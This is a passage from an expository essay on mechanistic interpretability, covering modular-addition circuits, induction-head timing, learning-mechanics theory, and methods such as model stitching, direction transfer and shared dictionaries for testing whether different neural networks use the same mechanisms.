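m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and a margin of one tenth, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies will do. A modulus ten times as large needs only two more. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks of all three designs and found the slow, logarithmic growth that this implies, and Nanda's five runs used three to five.

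This is a prediction about networks that nobody used to derive the formula, but it gives only a number of frequencies that is sufficient, and some networks learn far more. An MLP with one hidden layer that receives the numbers without a trainable first step learns about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding that step, or another layer, reduces the number to a few.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had published. In both, the inputs to the first-layer neurons for one frequency formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. A third design, which takes the two numbers side by side,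 produces a torus (a doughnut shape) that can be flattened into the disc.

The two groups measured different stages. Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on the scores, while the newer study looked at what enters the first-layer neurons. The scores depended much more strongly on the distance between a and b in the pizza network, but both networks could begin the same way and diverge later. Whether they would then count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description leaves out, as it did with bacteria that run the Krebs cycle backwards.

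Sometimes an apparent difference comes from the measuring tool. Networks that multiply modulo p seemed to need nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a frequency analysis suited to addition. For any prime p, the powers of some number run through all the remainders from 1 to p − 1, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent shows that a transformer trained on multiplication uses only a few frequencies, and that its algorithm is the one for addition. The schema also extends to other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, after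 training it on pictures of sums.

### Constants that training chooses

Physiologists who applied the squid equations to other tissues kept their form and measured new constants. Interpretability researchers have done something similar with modular addition, keeping the sum of cosines and measuring each network's frequencies and weights. A heart cell's constants differ from a squid's because its channels differ, and they change how it fires. A network's frequencies, however, hardly affect how well it performs the task. Nanda's five runs had nearly the same error on unseen pairs, between 2.0 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. In that respect the frequencies are more like the pairings in Crick's frozen accident, where another choice might have worked as well.

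Theorists can now explain why a neuron settles on a particular frequency, at least in simplified networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer, very small starting weights and neurons that square their input. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. Early in training, the frequencies grow independently, at rates that depend on their starting sizes and on how well the phases of the neuron's input and output weights line up. One frequency outgrows the rest and comes to dominate the neuron, and a researcher could predict which one from the random starting weights. Hodgkin and Huxley had no comparable theory to predict the constants in their model, so they had to measure every one.

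Two related papers study how training proceeds. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that a network of this kind will acquire its waves in steps, and a test with a signal built from three waves matched the prediction. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) approximates the equation for how the weights change and finds that its second-order terms alone are enough for a network to learn to answer unseen sums. These results depend on a task with exact symmetry and a complete list of questions, neither of which natural text has.

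### When circuits form in language models

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that researchers know more about how induction heads work than about when and why they form. The timing is fairly regular, and in the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. To test what the timing depends on, Olsson's group also built the previous-token head's contribution directly into the attention calculation of some models. Barez and colleagues report that this let the induction circuit form within a single layer. They value this kind of experiment because removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it, not whether the circuit's formation gave the model the ability.

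Trott's curve for the rise of previous-token heads covers many language models with one equation. But Trott fitted it to all the networks together, and it describes when the heads appear, not what they compute. Fitting the curve to the smallest networks and using it to predict the largest would be closer to what Hodgkin and Huxley did when they calculated the speed of the nerve impulse. To match the physiologists' refits, researchers would need an equation for the circuit's output, fitted in one language model and tested in another with new constants. Work on modular addition provides an example, but only in small networks.

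Other measures can pick out a circuit that researchers already know. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied a small model with two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. It measured susceptibility, or how parts of the model respond to different patterns in text. One of the main directions of variation in susceptibility matched the induction circuit, which favours repeated patterns while the rest of the network tends to suppress them.

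### A mechanics of learning

A different research programme starts from equations for training as a whole. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is already emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. Their case rests on five lines of evidence:

- **Solvable cases.** If one removes the nonlinear steps from a network, theorists can work out its training exactly under certain starting conditions. Such a network learns the components of a task one after another, strongest first.
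- **Useful limits.** Networks become simpler to describe as the number of neurons grows towards infinity, much as the ideal gas law assumes endlessly many particles. Depending on how one scales the starting weights, the network's internal features either barely move during training or change substantially.
- **Simple empirical laws.** A network's error on new data falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. These relations are known as scaling laws.
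- **Settings that theorists can separate.** Under the right scaling, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) stays nearly the same as a network gets wider, so developers can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.
- **Universal behaviour.** Diffusion models with different designs, given the same starting noise, produce nearly identical images.

One of the empirical laws has a short derivation. If the error is a valley with curvature λ and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at once, the steepest curvature rises to about 2/η (200 when η is 0.01) and stays there. In a simple valley, training would diverge beyond this point, but the more complicated shape of a real network's error pushes the weights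 back towards flatter regions.

Most of these results concern aggregates, such as error averaged over many examples. Simon and colleagues think laws are easiest to find at this level, and they don't expect to track individual weights in large models. They also point out that researchers here have an advantage over those in most sciences, because they write the training equations themselves and can record every weight. The difficulty is that billions of weights interact.

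They describe interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. On this view, interpretability finds circuits and works out what they do, while learning mechanics explains why training produces them. They compare learning mechanics to evolution in biology. Learning mechanics would then give interpretability researchers a reason to extend a finding to new networks, as shared descent does for biologists.

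### Whether the theory will reach individual circuits

Simon and colleagues raise and answer several objections, including that the networks theorists can solve are primitive compared with a language model. They accept that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but argue that partial theories already help, for instance in choosing training settings. This is a good answer for engineers but a weaker one for interpretability researchers, because a rule for scaling the learning rate doesn't identify circuits.

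Another difficulty is that interpretability is concerned with meaning. Nobody can write down a formula for telling cats from dogs by their pixels, and Simon and colleagues concede that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They want it to make interpretability's assumptions precise, such as that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, or that a circuit occupies only a few components. Researchers might then be able to use the theory to work out when these assumptions hold. For now this is mostly a plan, since Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among their open problems.

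A third objection is that the important structure is in the data, so researchers need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers need both, and hope that a small number of statistics will capture what a network learns from. Modular addition partly supports them. Theorists could predict frequencies there because they knew everything about the data, so the method works where a theory of the data exists. For ordinary text, theorists still cannot predict even the exponents of the scaling laws in realistic settings.

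The reliance on aggregates seems the most serious problem for anyone interested in circuits. Nanda's five networks had almost the same error but used different frequencies, so a theory that predicted only the error could not distinguish them. Some facts about circuits are also aggregates, such as the number of frequencies a network uses or the point in training when previous-token heads appear, and these have been fairly predictable. Which frequencies a network uses and which heads take on a given role depend on the random starting weights. Theorists have traced that dependence in simplified arithmetic networks, but doing so in a language model would mean following many interacting heads through billions of tokens.

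## Linking experiments between neural networks

Nobody can yet fit an equation to a circuit in one language model and test it in another, so researchers who want to know whether two networks work the same way have to compare them directly. They could take a part out of one network and see whether it works in another, as in the experiments that put toad and guinea pig transfer RNA on bacterial ribosomes.

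### Why a transplant needs a connecting map

Researchers could add transfer RNA directly to a foreign extract because ribosomes from distant species still accept it. Two networks trained from different seeds have no such shared interface. A network's internal state at any layer is a long list of numbers, and nothing fixes what each number stands for. Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain why in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Multiplying the state at one layer by an invertible matrix, and building the inverse into the layers that follow, can change every number in that state but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. There is therefore no reason to expect the fiftieth number in one network to match the fiftieth in another, and the two lists may not even have the same length.

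Experimenters get around this by fitting a map. They run both networks on the same text, record the internal states h_A and h_B, and look for a matrix W and a list of constants b such that

h_B ≈ W h_A + b

The biological experiments had no such map, and a flexible enough map can produce agreement by itself. Networks derived from the same model can be linked without one. For example, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues put internal states from fine-tuned models directly into Llama-7B, the model they came from.

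### Joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another

In model stitching, experimenters run the early layers of network A, pass the resulting state through a fitted map, and run the late layers of network B on the output. Chen, Merullo and colleagues did this with three pairs of language models, each pair from a single family, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). The table gives each network's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Lower is better, and giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would result in a loss of about 10.8.

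| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Early layers of smaller, late layers of larger | Early layers of larger, late layers of smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six joined networks work, which would be surprising if the two halves had nothing in common. Chen and colleagues say the smaller model limits the result, which fits one GPT-2 combination well, since its loss almost equals GPT-2 small's. The other five did clearly worse than the smaller model alone, so joining the networks must also hurt performance.

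A success of this kind shows that B's late layers can use A's information after a change of coordinates, but not that A's early layers produced it the way B's do. It may not even show that the two networks had the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognize greyscale handwritten digits, with 99.0% accuracy, and another to tell apart ten plain patches of colour. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers and trained the map between them so that each colour produced one of the ten digit answers. The joined network was 100% accurate wherever they made the join, although its inputs were colour patches rather than digits.

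Next they left out the first network and instead generated ten random lists of numbers, one for each answer, and 6,000 noisy copies of each list. The digit network's late layers classified these correctly too. A network trained on photographs gets 76% of its own test images right, but on this kind of noise it scored between 96.6% and 100% at four of the six join points and under 5% at the two earliest.

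This works because a linear map on a space with hundreds of dimensions can send ten separate points to almost any other ten. If the sender's states fall into clear clusters, the map can send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer, whatever the clusters stand for. When Smith and colleagues added noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy dropped. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had successfully joined late layers of one image network to much earlier layers of another, and similarly suggested that the map finds unfamiliar states that happen to give the right answers.

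The method of fitting the map therefore matters a great deal. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes training the map on the final answers from training it to reproduce the receiver's own internal states. Smith and colleagues trained on the answers. Because Chen and colleagues trained on the states, their map could not learn a shortcut to the next token, and their imperfect results are better evidence of similarity than the perfect scores on noise. But their pairs also shared a tokenizer and a family, so the experiment provides little evidence about models from different developers.

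### Moving a direction

A smaller transplant moves a single direction. To find a direction for positive sentiment, researchers can subtract a model's average internal state on negative reviews from its average state on positive ones. They can use this direction as a probe to score how positive a state is, or for steering, by adding it to a state to make the model's output more positive.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using maps they fitted on neutral Wikipedia sentences. Moving a steering direction from model A to model B requires a map from A to B. Using A's probe on B requires a map from B to A, because B's states must be translated into A's coordinates before the probe can score them.

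The moved probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For instance, if that model's own probe scored 0.90 and chance was 0.50, a moved probe scoring 0.84 would keep 85%. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

The maps were trained without the labelled texts, so nobody could have tuned them to the two concepts. This avoided the weakness of joining networks through a map trained on the answers. Murphy and Brostow restricted the map further, to a rotation. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can succeed only if the two models already arrange their directions in much the same shape. For each word, they calculated the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the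 rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, where it recovered 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map.

They even moved a direction from a text-only language model into one that also takes images. They subtracted the direction for "dog" from the one for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the second model's internal state for a photograph of a dog. The model then described the photograph as showing an elephant. The change occurred only in the part of the image where they had added the direction.

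When a direction works in a new model, we learn that the model's later layers respond to it, but not how either model normally produces it. Loewi's experiment with two frog hearts similarly didn't show how the first heart had made the chemical. Success can also be uneven. Chen and colleagues moved directions that make Gemma models reply in a particular language, and these worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

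### One dictionary for several networks

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned directions. Researchers call the list a dictionary and hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. They usually train a separate dictionary for each network, but they can also train one for several networks, in which each entry has a corresponding direction in each network.

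Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, built a shared dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. They cut the training text into pieces that come out the same under all four tokenizers. Each network has its own mapping from its state to the shared entries and back, and uses 128 entries at a time. The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the networks' states as separate dictionaries did. When each network's entries were selected separately, an average of about 59 of the 128 were the same across all four.

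Training encouraged this agreement by penalizing the dictionary when the entries for one network failed to reconstruct another's state. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimizes two of their three criteria for sharing. The results they did not train for are more informative. When a written description of an entry clearly fitted one network, it tended to fit the others too, with correlations above 0.9. But scores for how an entry affects a network's output correlated at only 0.48 between networks. The shared entries therefore appear in similar contexts but have partly different effects on each network's output.

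Other shared dictionaries have the same bias. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained a shared dictionary on two independently trained models with different designs and concluded that the standard method overestimates what such models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tried to correct this by reserving a tenth of the dictionary for shared features, leaving the rest to capture differences.

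### Swapping one variable

The experiments so far move whatever the map will carry. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, starts instead from a hypothesis about a particular variable and tests it by the same intervention in both networks. In his main task, a network reads some number of items and must then produce the same number of responses, so the variable is the count. Suppose that network A has read seven items and network B has read three:

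1. Rotate each network's internal state so that the count occupies a few coordinates of its own.
2. Replace those coordinates in B's state with A's, and rotate the state back.
3. Let B continue. If the two networks represent the count in the same way, B should now produce seven responses.

Grant trained the rotations to work from A to B, from B to A, and between two runs of the same network, then reported the accuracy of the worst direction. This is the closest of these methods to the experiment that put alanine on cysteine's transfer RNA, because in both the experimenters predict a specific wrong result. A flexible map is more likely to restore normal performance by luck than to produce a particular error on new sequences.

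Grant compared small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running state, and found that ordinary stitching was almost perfect even when the map could carry only two dimensions. The two-way method needed about four. Stitching replaces the whole state, so the map only has to produce one usable state for each answer, and it can draw on parts of A's state that A never uses.

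Grant's method also found differences that other measures missed. By two standard measures, recurrent networks and transformers were fairly similar on the counting task, but swapping the count between them worked badly. The transformers recompute the count at each step from the earlier items, whereas the recurrent networks carry it from one step to the next. Swapping the count also worked badly between recurrent networks trained to report it exactly and others trained to round it or give its remainder when divided by four.

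The rotation is still a fitted map, and Grant notes that it may not remove all the irrelevant activity. Experimenters also have to restrict the kind of map they allow. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

### Testing for a shared interpretation

Grant needed a hypothesis about the variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what that algorithm is. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This avoids the problem, raised in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm.

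In practice, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they ask which is more similar to network A, one of A's own variants or network B. They do the same starting from B and repeat the whole procedure n times. The measure of similarity is how well a linear map can turn one network's states into the other's. If s is the number of times that a network's own variant was at least as close as the other network, the score, which they call congruity, is

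1 − |s/n − 1|

With n = 100, there are 200 comparisons. If the network's own variant is closer in all of them, the score is 0. If it is closer in 100 of them, the other network is as close as a variant would be, and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformer variants of each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test detected broad resemblances as well as exact matches.

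They then compared how GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters complete "John gave a drink to". Earlier circuit studies had found one algorithm in GPT-2 and a somewhat different one in Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

The result for language models is weaker evidence than the result for the built networks. GPT-2 and Pythia models differ in training data and design as well as in their circuits, so a test that only detected whether two models come from the same family would give similar scores. A better check would use two models from the same family with different algorithms, or two from different families with the same algorithm. The method also depends on finding the circuit correctly, because the variants preserve the algorithm only if the altered components play no part in it.

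### What counts as evidence of a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience for five principles about moving from a result to a claim about a mechanism:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
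- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Find out how the parts' roles depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and sizes, and reconsider the original choice of part if something else proves more stable.

They add that all of these depend on how one measures. Sadeghi and Becker's results show the difference between containing information and using it. Even within a single model, the direction that best detected a concept usually differed from the one that best changed the output (in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept).

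The most important distinction for linking experiments is between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. Removing an attention head may lower accuracy in two networks even if the head does a different job in each. Removing a head could also make two networks that do a job in the same way look different, if only one of them has a spare head for that job. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that when they removed an attention head, later components often partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied from one input to another.

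Neuroscientists have met similar problems. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches that stop singing properly when experimenters briefly silence one brain region, because the silencing disturbs other regions downstream, but recover after permanent damage to the same region. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor cortex region recovers quickly after experimenters silence that half, but does not recover in time if they silence both. Comparing the two interventions showed that each half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Removing heads both separately and together gives the same kind of information about networks. To show what a head does, researchers also need to state beforehand what operation it performs and which later quantities should and should not change when they alter it. Grant's swap meets this standard for the count.

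Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that feature dictionaries do not break a network's activity into a unique set of basic units. For example, an entry for Einstein in one dictionary could be split into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people. The same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large dictionaries on one Llama model from different seeds and found that the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. A failure to match features between two networks therefore means little unless researchers also compare two dictionaries of the same network. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the spaces occupied by groups of features are more reproducible than individual features, so those may be better to compare.

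The measure can also change the answer. Murphy and Brostow scored the similarity of internal states across language models at 0.76, but the score rose to 0.88 when they limited extreme values. Smith and colleagues found a contradiction in a common reading of stitching results, that if network A's early layers improve network B's accuracy, A has the better representation. In their experiments with colours and digits, some joins improved accuracy in both directions, which would make each representation better than the other.

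### Full access, exact copies and retraining

Some of these problems are easier to deal with in networks than in organisms. A researcher with a network's weights can record and change every number inside it, whereas a neuroscientist can often record from brain cells but not alter them precisely. Grant imitated the neuroscientist's position by treating one network as readable but not changeable. An ordinary map fitted under that restriction transferred states well into the accessible network and much worse into the restricted one. Requiring altered states to resemble recorded ones helped, but he could confirm this only because he could in fact intervene in the restricted network.

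Researchers can also copy a network exactly and run both copies on the same input, changing one part in one of them. Any difference in the output then comes from that change. Katz and Miledi had no such control when they gave a frog's nerve identical stimuli, which sometimes released transmitter and sometimes did not. But a thousand copies of GPT-2 still count as one network, so to study more networks researchers have to train new ones from different seeds.

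Retraining is most useful for building controls, which show how often a test gives a false match. In swaps between species, biologists mostly have to guess this rate. Smith and colleagues could build networks that relied on colour or on shape, and Sun and Toneva could build hundreds whose algorithm they already knew. In the colour and digit experiments, mismatched networks joined successfully at every layer, so a successful join there was almost no evidence of shared information. Sun and Toneva's test, however, gave scores close to zero when one network sorted and the other counted.

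So far these controls exist mainly for small networks and simple tasks. Nobody knows how to build a large language model with a chosen algorithm inside it, and training many large models from different random seeds is very expensive. Researchers who check a test on small networks and then use it on a large model are therefore extrapolating from one system to another, much as biologists do.
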